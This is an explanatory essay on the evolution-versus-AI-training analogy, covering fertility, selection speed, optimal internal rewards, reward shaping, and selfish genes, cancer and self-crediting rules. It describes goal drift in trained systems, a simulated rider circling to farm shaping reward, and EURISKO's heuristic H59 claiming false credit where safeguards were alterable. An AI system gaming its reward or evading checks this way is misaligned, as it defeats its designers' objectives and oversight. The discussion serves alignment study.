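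Sotala also argues that people limited the size of their families long before modern times. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, tend to have small families, while farmers, who can put children to work, have larger ones. In his view, people have always weighed children against other things, and modern conditions have only changed the result. He cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them.

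This is persuasive about psychology, but it does not remove the mismatch. As leogao points out, the argument for a mismatch requires only that people's old desires now have different consequences, not that people have acquired new ones. Sotala accepts this weaker claim in his reply. He rejects the stronger claim that a trained system's behaviour will by default become unrecognisable. Human history gives little support to the stronger claim, since a modern reader can understand what Homer's characters want and why.

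Having fewer children could still increase fitness if it made each child so successful that the parents ended up with more descendants, as may sometimes have happened among foragers. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*, which followed the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. Smaller families produced richer and better educated descendants, but not more of them. In modern Sweden, having few children therefore appears to lower fitness.

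### Success in numbers

Cannell thinks the argument has the result backwards. If an ordinary great ape species counts as a mild success, he says, humans have done more than 10,000 times better. The feared outcome was that a powerful new kind of mind would pursue its own ends and reduce the original score to zero. In evolution, this would mean that some species became too intelligent to bother reproducing and died out. Archaeologists have found no evidence of this, such as ruined cities built by intelligent dinosaurs. He grants that this evidence is biased, since we would not be here to look if it had happened to us.

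It doesn't trouble him that particular people fail to have children, because in many species only a small minority reproduce, and selection depends on some individuals failing while others succeed. He also points to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, sometimes committing crimes to do it. He argues that a population can do well by a measure even if nearly all its members are pursuing something else.

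TekhneMakre replies that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not their total number of copies grows. A gene A might make its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, while each copy of A makes everyone reproduce slightly less. A rival gene B might make its carriers reproduce slightly less, while each copy of B helps everyone reproduce. When the environment can support only a fixed number of individuals, A spreads to the whole species and B disappears, even if A eventually drives the species extinct. A large population is therefore not a reliable sign that its members' goals agree with what selection favours.

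Many people pass up obvious opportunities to increase the relative frequency of their genes. Few men are keen to donate sperm, for example, although it is an easy way to have more children. TekhneMakre also argues that population growth was a by-product of farming and medicine, which people developed for their own reasons. For a while this produced more copies of human DNA, but people might later use their power to do something that produces fewer.

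Cannell's evidence rules out the version of the argument in which intelligence quickly destroys the species that has it, but it does not show that people's goals track fitness now. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had also changed position, concluding that evolution has no utility function (a consistent ranking of outcomes) and that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution. The narrower comparison still holds if TekhneMakre is right, because it requires only a process that selects strongly for one thing and produces minds that pursue another.

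### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope objects to the comparison itself in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Genes build a brain that learns most human behaviour, and it learns much faster than genes change. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Most animals lose everything they have learned when they die. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and if even one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The figure is a rough guess, but even if it were a thousand times too high, culture would still be much faster.

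Pope thinks this explains why human abilities advanced so quickly, and that AI training contains no comparable store of discarded learning to release. He also explains contraception by treating people who grow up in cities as a fresh training run. Their genes are nearly the same as their ancestors', but a new brain learns from new experiences and acquires different values. The usual account instead holds that selection trained humans on the savannah and then deployed them in cities. In Pope's view, an AI developer would reproduce the human case only by building a second learner inside the first, rewarding it for something other than human values, giving it billions of times as much optimisation as the first, and never stepping in to correct it.

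Even if all of this is right, evolution still shows that selecting on behaviour in one set of situations does not determine behaviour in others, whether selection shapes behaviour directly or through a learning brain. A fresh training run is also less reassuring than it sounds, since developers keep training new models on new data, and each may learn different values. In the discussion of *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a defender of Pope replies that the causes common to evolution and AI training play different roles in each, so any lesson that carries over will be trivial or obvious. Pope does seem to be right about the size and speed of the divergence, as evolution provides very little evidence of how far a trained network's goals will drift.

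His argument also implies that developers can act on a bad goal sooner than natural selection can. A parent's genes cannot change in response to what a child learns at school, and selection acts only when some people leave more descendants than others, which takes a generation, or about 25 years. Developers can interrupt a system and train it further whenever they like, though the training may not remove the bad goal.

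### Is selection raising fertility?

If some people have fewer children because of their genes, selection should now be making those genes rarer. Reliable contraception may strengthen this effect, because wanting children now makes much more difference to how many a couple has than it did when sex led to children anyway. Selection could favour people who want children more, start having them earlier, or are careless with contraception. None of these traits would make anyone care about genetic fitness, but any of them could bring behaviour back towards maximising it.

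Commenters under Cannell's essay disagree about whether this will happen. One says groups with low fertility will shrink and natural selection is "error correcting". Another replies that group differences are mostly cultural, and that groups change their habits too quickly for selection on genes to have much effect. TekhneMakre thinks selection may already be making people pursue fitness more deliberately, but none of these commenters gives measurements.

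The simple version of Fisher's theorem in the previous section allows a rough estimate. With w as the number of children and h² as the genetically inherited share of its variation, the average rises each generation by

Δw̄ = h² × Var(w)/w̄

*Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) estimates from the DNA of British and Dutch women that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in number of children. If the average is 1.5 children and the variance is also 1.5, fertility rises by 0.1 children per generation and returns to the replacement level of about 2.1 in six generations, or roughly 180 years if a generation lasts 30.

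This assumes that nothing else changes. It may also be too slow, because children learn family habits from their parents as well as inheriting their genes. The United Nations' population forecasts assumed that fertility would settle around a long-term level in countries that had completed the fall to small families. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) replaced this assumption with a model in which children partly share their parents' tendency to have large or small families. In this model, people from large families make up more of each generation, so fertility rises and the world's population ends up larger than the UN expected.

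Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) had reached a more conditional result in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. They modelled low fertility as the effect of new lifestyles that people pick up from their parents and from the rest of society. If only one such lifestyle appears, fertility eventually rises again, because people who resist it have more children and pass on their resistance. But if new ones keep arriving quickly enough, fertility can stay low indefinitely, because resistance to one may not carry over to the next. Fertility has kept falling in many rich countries since both papers appeared, which fits the second outcome better, although a few years is too short to test a forecast about generations.

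Genetic studies have found selection acting on humans, but slowly. *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) compared genetic scores with numbers of children among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. People whose genes predicted more education had fewer children. Beauchamp estimated that this reduced education by about one and a half months per generation, far less than the actual increase in schooling. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) also found a decline in Iceland, where the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade among nearly 130,000 people born between 1910 and 1990. The full genetic effect could be two or three times as large, because the score captures only part of the genetic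 influence on education.

These results show that natural selection continues in modern societies, but they are weaker evidence that it is correcting misaligned sub-goals. The scores predict education, which goes with later births and smaller families in these populations but need not do so everywhere. *Hidden heritability due to heterogeneity across seven populations* (Tropf, Lee and colleagues, 2017) found that estimates of the genetic influence on family size were much smaller when the researchers pooled countries and generations than when they looked within each one. A plausible reason is that a gene that leads to more children in one setting has a different effect in another. If so, variants that selection favours for several generations may stop mattering when customs change.

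### When the environment moves faster

Whether selection catches up depends on the strength of selection, the length of a generation and the speed of the change. In a textbook example that Sotala reproduces, one type of organism leaves four offspring for every three that another leaves. If the first type starts as half the population, it makes up almost 90% after seven generations. That takes seven years in peppered moths, which breed once a year. It would take about 175 years in humans, and few human genes affect the number of children nearly as much.

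Continuous change makes this harder. Suppose that selection closes a fraction r of the gap between a population's average trait and the best value for current conditions, while the best value moves by an amount k each generation. If the gap is now g, in the next generation it will be

g′ = (1 − r)g + k

and it eventually settles at k/r. If selection closes 5% of the gap per generation, the population remains 20 generations behind for as long as the change continues. With generations of 25 years, people would be suited to the conditions of five centuries earlier. If the change then stopped, the gap would take about 14 generations to halve.

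The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, fewer than three generations ago. If selection raises fertility by 0.1 children per generation, it would have added about a quarter of a child since then. In South Korea, fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to fewer than one by 2018.

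## When a divergent sub-goal serves the objective better

Cannell argued that a brain running on 20 watts will do better by using a set of proxies than by trying to calculate fitness. Researchers in reinforcement learning and economics have turned similar ideas into exact models. In these models, an agent with limited time, memory or information can score higher on the objective by pursuing something else, and selection then favours the divergent sub-goal instead of removing it.

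### Searching for the best reward

Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead ask which reward evolution should build into an animal that will then learn for itself. Their answer uses two loops. In the inner loop, an agent spends its life learning to collect as much of some internal reward r as it can. In the outer loop, a search procedure measures the fitness of that whole life and tries other rewards. The best one is

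r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of a life in which the agent learned from r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is an average over many lives in different environments. The search for r* is the optimal reward problem. This search selects rewards by fitness, but the agent learns only from r.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided by walls. Food stayed in one corner and water in another throughout each life, but the corners varied from life to life. Eating stopped the animal's hunger for one step and added one to its fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after each drink, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step.

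The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Rewarding the animal only for being fed worked very badly. The best reward function gave 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty. A hungry animal therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best one ignoring thirst included a penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the animals drank plenty but ate too little.

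The animals used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. With unlimited experience, they would learn the best behaviour, including the trips to the water, from the food reward alone. The dislike of thirst helps because their lives are finite, and it gives them immediate feedback about something that would otherwise take a long time to learn.

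A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside boxes, and an animal had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 rewards still made opening boxes attractive to a hungry animal. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. This did nothing for their fitness at the time, but they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

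These experiments find the best reward by trying every candidate, which *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out is impractical for larger problems. They don't show that natural selection would find that reward. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses a more realistic test, in which agents inherit rewards from their parents, learn during their lives, and die or reproduce according to their age and energy.

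### A bird that does better by caring less about worms

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, apply the same approach to a designer who builds an artificial agent. The designer's objective is both the measure used for selection and the intended goal, so only the agent's own reward can differ from it.

In the simulation, a bird moved around a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. One worm was always at the end of a corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it, and kept no record of where it had already looked. It could plan any number of steps ahead, but its planning model was wrong because it ignored everything the bird could not currently observe. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

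| Bird | Worms eaten per step | Equivalent over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.0000086 | fewer than 2 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 23,000 |

The bird that cared only about worms did far worse than one that moved at random. It probably found a worm by luck and then kept returning to the same spot. No new worm could appear there until the bird ate the worm at the end of another corridor, which it had no reason to visit.

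The best internal reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently. The second part was proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This made the bird patrol the corridors, and it ate more than 8,000 times as many worms as a bird rewarded only for eating.

In another version the bird could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The novelty reward helped at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. It made no difference to a bird that could not plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from having a goal different from its designer's. They built most of their environments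 to expose a particular limitation, but an internal reward also helped in a standard problem they had not designed, in which an agent learns to swing up a two-jointed arm.

### Why evolution would supply tastes

Evolution could in principle give animals better knowledge instead of extra desires. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why this is harder. Some animals happen to like carrots slightly more than others, and selection can favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the reasons. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require far more changes.

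In their model an animal decides whether to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it does not, and it has an imperfect impression of each. The value it places on survival is 1, and y is the pleasure it takes in eating itself. If δ is its estimate of p − q, it eats whenever y + δ is greater than zero. The best taste for eating satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. If its impressions are accurate in these borderline cases, the best y is zero, and an animal that wants only to survive and reproduce does better than one that also enjoys food. Otherwise selection favours a taste that cancels the error, so the size of the taste depends on the error and not on how valuable food is. By the same reasoning, an animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it doesn't need a separate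 liking for courtship.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The true value of q is always one third, but the animal's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When the animal is undecided, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 − y, with an average of (1 − y)/2. Setting this average equal to q gives y = 1/3. This taste for eating raises the animal's chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. An animal that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time without the taste, so the taste recovers less than half of the success lost by not knowing q.

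Fear can work in the same way. Suppose a swamp may contain snakes whose bite is always fatal. If it does, each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bitten, and anyone who isn't bitten sees no sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise causes a bad stomach ache. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but anyone who survives the mushroom learns to stop. Someone who crosses the snake-filled swamp every day gets no warning and has about an even chance of dying within two years. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why many people fear snakes even after being told the snakes are harmless, while few fear mushrooms.

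They also explain temptation as a response to information of uneven quality. A hunter who judges today's hunt too dangerous may well be right, since hunting conditions change and people can observe them. A judgement that there is enough food to leave a steak uneaten is less reliable, because famine can follow many good years. A constant strong liking for steak would send people on too many dangerous hunts, and a constant weak one would let them turn down too much food. People avoid both problems if they feel worse about an uneaten steak only when it is in front of them. Preferences can also help their owner by changing how rivals behave, but none of these examples involves rivals.

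### Bonuses that cannot mislead

An agent given a sub-goal to help it learn may pursue that sub-goal at the expense of the objective. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe a simulated rider that had to balance and reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but at first did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius near the starting point. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk in robot football, where a bonus for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

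Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus without this problem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. For a move from s to s′, add the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ makes a reward that arrives one step later worth γ times as much. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the discounted bonuses over an endless life add up to

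[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect that potential, so the bonuses cannot change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best.

Now let γ equal 1, and suppose that each lap of the rider's circle takes it 50 metres closer to the goal and then 50 metres away from it. With a bonus of one point per metre towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, the rider earns 50 points a lap and can keep circling forever. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the rider gains 50 points on the way in and loses 50 on the way out. The bonuses around any closed loop sum to zero like this for any potential.

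Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of bonus is certain to leave the best policy unchanged unless more is known about how actions change the state. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version of the main result in 1975, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the conditions for the converse by treating the bonus as a kind of gradient.

This guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which a limited agent may never find. A potential can help a bird that sees a worm but plans only a few steps ahead, because plans that end closer to the worm earn larger bonuses. But a potential based on what the bird observes could not have helped the bird that forgot where it had looked, because that bird already found the best plan under its faulty model, and such bonuses don't change which plan is best under any model. It needed a reward that changed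 what it was trying to do. Sorg and colleagues point out that work on shaping mostly aims to make agents settle on good behaviour sooner, while their bird did best when it never settled.

Designers therefore have to choose between a bonus that is always safe and one that may help more, but only under the right conditions. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses that aren't guaranteed to be safe.

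### How learning can shield inherited faults

In these examples the inherited reward improves what the agent learns. Learning also affects which inherited traits selection can act on. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a population whose members inherited a way of evaluating their situation and used it to learn how to act. Births and deaths resulted from the organisms' decisions, and the results supported the idea that learning and evolution can help each other. They then studied one successful population that eventually died out. They attribute its long survival partly to the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps good inherited traits to evolve, and its extinction partly to an effect they call shielding.

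Shielding occurs when learning masks a harmful inherited trait. Suppose an inborn habit of approaching predators would reduce an animal's number of offspring by 5%, but young animals learn to avoid predators in time to prevent 90% of the harm. The reduction in offspring that selection acts on, s, falls from 0.05 to 0.005. If one in every thousand offspring of animals without the habit is born with it (u = 0.001), the habit's expected share of the population, given by the balance u/s from the arithmetic of removal, rises from 2% to 20%. If learning prevents 99.9% of the harm, s is only 0.00005, and in a population with an effective size of 10,000 the habit can spread by chance. Nobody would notice this from the adults' behaviour. But if learning is disrupted, for example by the loss of experienced adults to imitate, many animals will show the dangerous habit at once.

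An inherited appetite can also escape selection this way if people learn to restrain it. Even in a population where everyone eats sensibly, many people might overeat without the customs that stop them.

Learning can also have the opposite effect. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* considers a useful trait that requires many genes to be right at once, so that having only most of them gives no benefit. An animal that can learn may supply the missing parts by trial and error. Animals with more of the right genes have less to learn and succeed sooner, so selection can build up the trait gradually. In the paper's simulation, each attempt at learning was almost as useful to the evolutionary search as producing and testing a new organism. Which effect dominates depends partly on how slow or dangerous learning is. If it is either, animals born with the right behaviour keep an advantage, but if learning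 is quick and reliable, that advantage nearly disappears.

### When the limits or the surroundings change

A taste that compensates for an error does harm once the error is gone. The table illustrates this with the example from Samuelson and Swinkels. It compares the animal's chance of success with no taste for eating and with a taste of one third, which was best in the original conditions.

| Conditions | No taste for eating | Taste of one third |
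|---|---|---|
| Original: not eating succeeds one time in three, but the animal does not know this | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| The animal learns the true figure | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Not eating now succeeds two times in three, but the animal does not know this | 66.7% | 59.9% |

In the second row the animal is better informed, but the taste cancels the whole benefit because the animal now eats every time, however risky that is. In the third row it knows as little as before, but going without food has become safer, as it has for most people in rich countries. The same taste is now a disadvantage of almost seven percentage points.

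Samuelson and Swinkels advise people to treat their urges as evidence about what used to work. They would take unease about a business deal seriously, because judging whom to trust has always mattered, but would resist the urge to put on 20 pounds before winter.

Some divergent sub-goals still work well when the surroundings change. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a bird had to get past a dark room in which it could not tell two squares apart. A bird rewarded only for worms kept going in and out of the same side. The best internal reward penalised the bird for being where its predictions kept failing, so it took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the bird rewarded only for worms. The researchers then used the same reward, unadjusted, where a powerful fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, nearly as many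 as with a reward tuned for the fan (0.0806) and more than twice as many as with a reward for worms alone (0.0335). The obstacle had changed, but in both places the bird's model of the world failed at a particular spot, and avoiding that spot still helped.

Designers can also adjust the sub-goal as conditions change. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that uses an agent's experience so far to improve its internal reward during its lifetime.

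## Conflict between a system and its parts

In the examples so far, a sub-goal spread only if the whole animal or agent that had it did well. But some parts of a system can spread at the expense of the parts around them. A gene can get into more than its share of an animal's sperm, a cell can keep dividing when its neighbours have stopped, and a rule in a computer program can receive credit for work other rules did. Whether such a trait lowers fitness depends on whether one counts the offspring of the whole or the copies of the part.

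### Selection at two levels

The Price equation covers this case if one applies it twice, first to the wholes and then, inside its copying term, to the parts of each whole. Suppose that every whole has the same number of parts. Whole j has an average trait value Z_j, and its parts leave W_j successors each on average. If the parts copy themselves perfectly, the average inside whole j can change only because some of its parts leave more successors than others:

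ΔZ_j = Cov_j(w, z)/W_j

Cov_j is the covariance among the parts of that one whole. Putting this into the copying term, E(WΔZ)/w̄, cancels W_j and gives

Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E[Cov_j(w, z)]/w̄

When a trait harms the whole but helps the part, selection between wholes acts against it while selection within them favours it. The trait declines only if selection between wholes is stronger than the average selection within them.

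Which term is larger depends partly on where the variation lies. Suppose that a part with the trait leaves b more successors than a part without it in the same whole. Parts in a whole where every part has the trait leave c fewer successors each than parts in a whole where none has it, and the harm is proportional in between. Let F be the fraction of the trait's total variance that lies between wholes. The trait declines when

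cF > b(1 − F)

If wholes are random collections of n parts, F is 1/n, and the trait declines only if c is more than n − 1 times b. With ten parts to a whole, a trait that gives a part a 1% advantage spreads unless it puts the whole at a disadvantage of more than 9%. If each whole instead grows from a single part, its parts start out identical and F is 1. A trait that harms the whole at all then declines, although new mutations can bring it back.

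### Genes that bias their own transmission

Most animals have two copies of each gene and put one of them at random into each sperm or egg, so a gene can usually spread only by helping the animal have more offspring. But some genes get into more than half of a carrier's sperm or eggs, which biologists call meiotic drive.

Suppose that a driving gene reaches 90% of a carrier's sperm or eggs, and that carriers have a fraction s fewer offspring. While the gene is rare, nearly every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier. In a population of stable size, an ordinary gene leaves one copy of itself per generation on average, while the driving gene leaves

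2 × 0.9 × (1 − s)

This is greater than 1 whenever s is below about 44%. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, derive the same condition in a more general form. They also show that the gene then spreads to the whole population if one copy does as much harm as two.

If the gene reduces an animal's offspring by 30%, it becomes about ten times as common in its first ten generations. Once every animal has two copies, driving can't make the gene more common and selection has no differences left to act on, but every animal still has 30% fewer offspring.

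The best-known example in mammals is the t haplotype, a group of linked genes in house mice. According to *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, males with one copy passed it to 90% of their offspring in laboratory crosses, but females passed it to only 52%, about the usual half. If females transmit it to exactly half their offspring, the condition becomes (0.9 + 0.5)(1 − s) > 1, and the t haplotype spreads when rare if it reduces its carriers' fitness (s) by less than about 29%, rather than 44%.

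Embryos with two copies die. This hardly matters while the t haplotype is rare, because few embryos inherit it from both parents, but it matters more as carriers become common. If males pass it to a fraction m of their offspring, and there are no other costs, the share of adults with one copy settles at

H = 1 − √(1/m − 1)

When male carriers pass the t haplotype to 90% of their embryos (m = 0.9), two thirds of adults are carriers and a fifth of all embryos die. Selection between mice stops the haplotype from spreading further but does not get rid of it.

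Wild mice carry the t haplotype much less often than such models predict. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) found that it became rarer in a wild population over five and a half years, even though females with one copy lived longer than females with none. The transmission bias and the deaths of embryos could not explain the fall. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020) found that 47% of 682 litters had more than one father, and that males with the t haplotype did especially badly when their sperm competed with another male's. Females mating with more than one male can therefore limit the spread of the t haplotype without any gene that switches it off.

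*Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* (Runge and Lindholm, 2021) found that mice carrying the t haplotype were also more likely to leave home. Leaving a crowded population could help the t haplotype avoid sperm competition, since females in crowded places more often mate with several males. But the tendency to leave did not depend on local density in the experiments, so this explanation remains uncertain.

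### The parliament of genes

In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh gave a reason to expect that most genes that increase their own transmission by harming the animal will fail in the long run. Such a gene also harms nearly all the animal's other genes, which gain nothing in return, so a mutation in any of them that stops it from doing this can spread. Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which a small "cabal" faces a much larger majority.

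Scott and West tested this argument with a model of a gene that distorts some trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, and thereby reaches more offspring. A gene elsewhere in the genome can suppress it, but suppression also does the animal some harm. The suppressor spreads if it does less harm than the distortion. Weak distorters can therefore persist, while strong ones lead to the spread of suppressors.

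Suppose that a distorter of strength k reaches a fraction (1 + k)/2 of a carrier's offspring and reduces the number of offspring by a fraction k/2, while suppression reduces the number by 10%. A distorter of strength 0.1 reduces it by only 5%, so the suppressor does not spread. But successively stronger distorters can replace the weak one, and without suppression this would continue until carriers lost half their offspring. Once the strength passes 0.2, the loss from distortion exceeds 10% and the suppressor spreads. Competition among distorters therefore makes them more likely to trigger suppression.

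Whether the distorter persists depends on when the suppressor is active. If the suppressor is active only in animals that have the distorter, suppression lowers only their fitness, and selection eliminates the distorter. If the suppressor is always active, it lowers every animal's fitness, and the distorter becomes harmless but can stay in the population. The animals' traits alone would not show which of these had happened.

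This version of the model assumes that suppressors arise easily. Scott and West also ran simulations without that assumption, in which distorters and suppressors kept appearing across the genome, and the majority still generally prevailed. However, their conclusions apply to genes that benefit from distorting a trait. Some driving genes instead kill sperm that lack them, and gain nothing from the other harm they cause the animal.

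Suppression can evolve against sperm killers too. *Segregation Distorter*, a group of genes in fruit flies, kills sperm whose chromosomes contain a particular target sequence. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 90 fly strains and found widespread suppressors, although flies could also have escaped by losing the target sequence.

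Some suppressors are as selfish as the genes they oppose. One driving gene in fission yeast poisons the spores that do not inherit it. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a suppressor of this gene that protects only the spores that inherit the suppressor, so the poison increases the suppressor's share of the survivors. The suppressor still helps the yeast overall, but it protects fewer spores than Leigh's picture of a common interest might suggest.

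In experiments with flour beetles, *The impact of local population genetic background* found that a common suppressor could sometimes eliminate a driving gene from a population. But *Ancient gene drives* describes driving genes that have persisted at stable frequencies, possibly for hundreds of thousands of years. *Selfish genetic elements* explains that suppressed driving genes often become detectable when two populations interbreed, because hybrid offspring can inherit the gene without its suppressor.

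Plants provide a well-known example of such hidden conflict. Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen, but mitochondria, the structures that release energy in cells, have a few genes of their own that usually pass to the next generation only through seeds. A mitochondrial gene that stops the plant from making pollen therefore spreads if the plant makes even slightly more seeds as a result. Biologists call this loss of pollen cytoplasmic male sterility.

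Nuclear genes pass through both seeds and pollen. If an ordinary plant leaves on average one unit of offspring by each route, and a sterile plant makes 5% more seeds but no pollen, the mitochondrial gene gains 5% while the nuclear genes lose 47.5%. Selection therefore strongly favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production. These restorer genes usually silence the mitochondrial gene without removing it. Plant breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing a sterile line, which cannot pollinate itself, with a line whose restorer genes make the offspring fertile again.

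### Cancer as failed policing

A human body grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells start out nearly identical, and selection among them has almost nothing to act on at first. But cells mutate as they divide, and a mutant that divides more than its neighbours becomes more common. If a line of cells grows by 1% a day, it doubles every 70 days and reaches a billion cells, about a gram of tumour, in less than six years. Selection among people is slower, because less than a quarter of a human generation passes in that time.

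*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating within a cooperative body. Healthy cells limit their own division, die when the body needs them to, divide up the work, share resources, and maintain the environment around them. Cancer cells fail to cooperate in each of these ways. For example, a tumour cell may keep dividing despite signals to stop, or take more than its share of nutrients.

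Selection among people cannot eliminate cancer cells, since most cancers start with new mutations and die with the patient. It can favour inherited defences, such as DNA repair, self-destruction of damaged cells, and immune cells that kill the damaged cells that remain. These defences have to work in every new body, and they become less reliable with age, when selection is weakest.

Selection inside a tumour may eventually favour cooperation again. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that clusters of cancer cells could outcompete others if their members make growth signals that help the whole cluster, or if some cells stop dividing and support those that continue. This is still a hypothesis, but such cooperation would benefit the tumour and make the disease worse for the patient.

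### Rules that compete for credit

Some computer programs also consist of parts that compete with one another. When several parts contribute to a success, the program has to divide the credit among them, a problem AI researchers call credit assignment. If it divides the credit wrongly, a useless or harmful part can flourish.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to discover new concepts and further heuristics. The program designed fleets that won a national war game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Each heuristic had a Worth score from 0 to 1,000, based on how useful it had been, and the program generally gave priority to heuristics with higher scores.

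EURISKO often corrected its own mistakes. In one case, it replaced "and" with "or" in one condition of a successful heuristic. The new version appeared relevant much more often but was useful no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, tried each part of the time, and eventually kept two.

Another heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not tell why until he watched it run and saw that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Selection on Worth could not remove H59, because the false credit raised its Worth. Exploits like this were hard to prevent, since the heuristics could alter any part of the program, including any safeguard. Lenat finally moved a small amount of code to an area that the heuristics could not change.

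A different bad heuristic was a rule to delete every heuristic that EURISKO had written. When EURISKO followed the rule, it happened to delete the rule itself among the first. Lenat acknowledges that this was luck, and it would not have helped against H59.

John Holland's classifier systems, developed around the same time, distribute credit much like a market. Each system consists of many if-then rules, and each rule has a score called its strength. Rules that match the current situation bid for a chance to act. The winners give the strength they bid to the rules that acted just before them, and when a reward arrives, the rules active at that moment usually share it. Credit can therefore eventually reach rules that only set up a later success. An evolutionary procedure then copies strong rules, with some changes, and deletes weak ones.

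Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives. Suppose that four rules succeed 80% of the time and split a reward of 100, so each earns 20 on average. A fifth rule then joins and interferes, lowering the success rate to 70%, and each rule now earns 14 on average. The system and the four useful rules are worse off, but the fifth rule gains as long as it bids less than 14. Holland's method does not remove this free rider and may copy it.

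A rule can also do harm because it is too general. For example, turning left might earn 1,000 in one situation and turning right might earn 100 in another, equally common one, with the wrong turn earning nothing in either. A rule that always turns left earns 500 on average, while a rule that turns right only in the second situation earns 100. The always-left rule is therefore stronger and outbids the correct rule in the second situation. Kovacs's *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* shows that this problem depends on the rewards. If turning right in the second situation also earned 1,000, the correct rule would be stronger.

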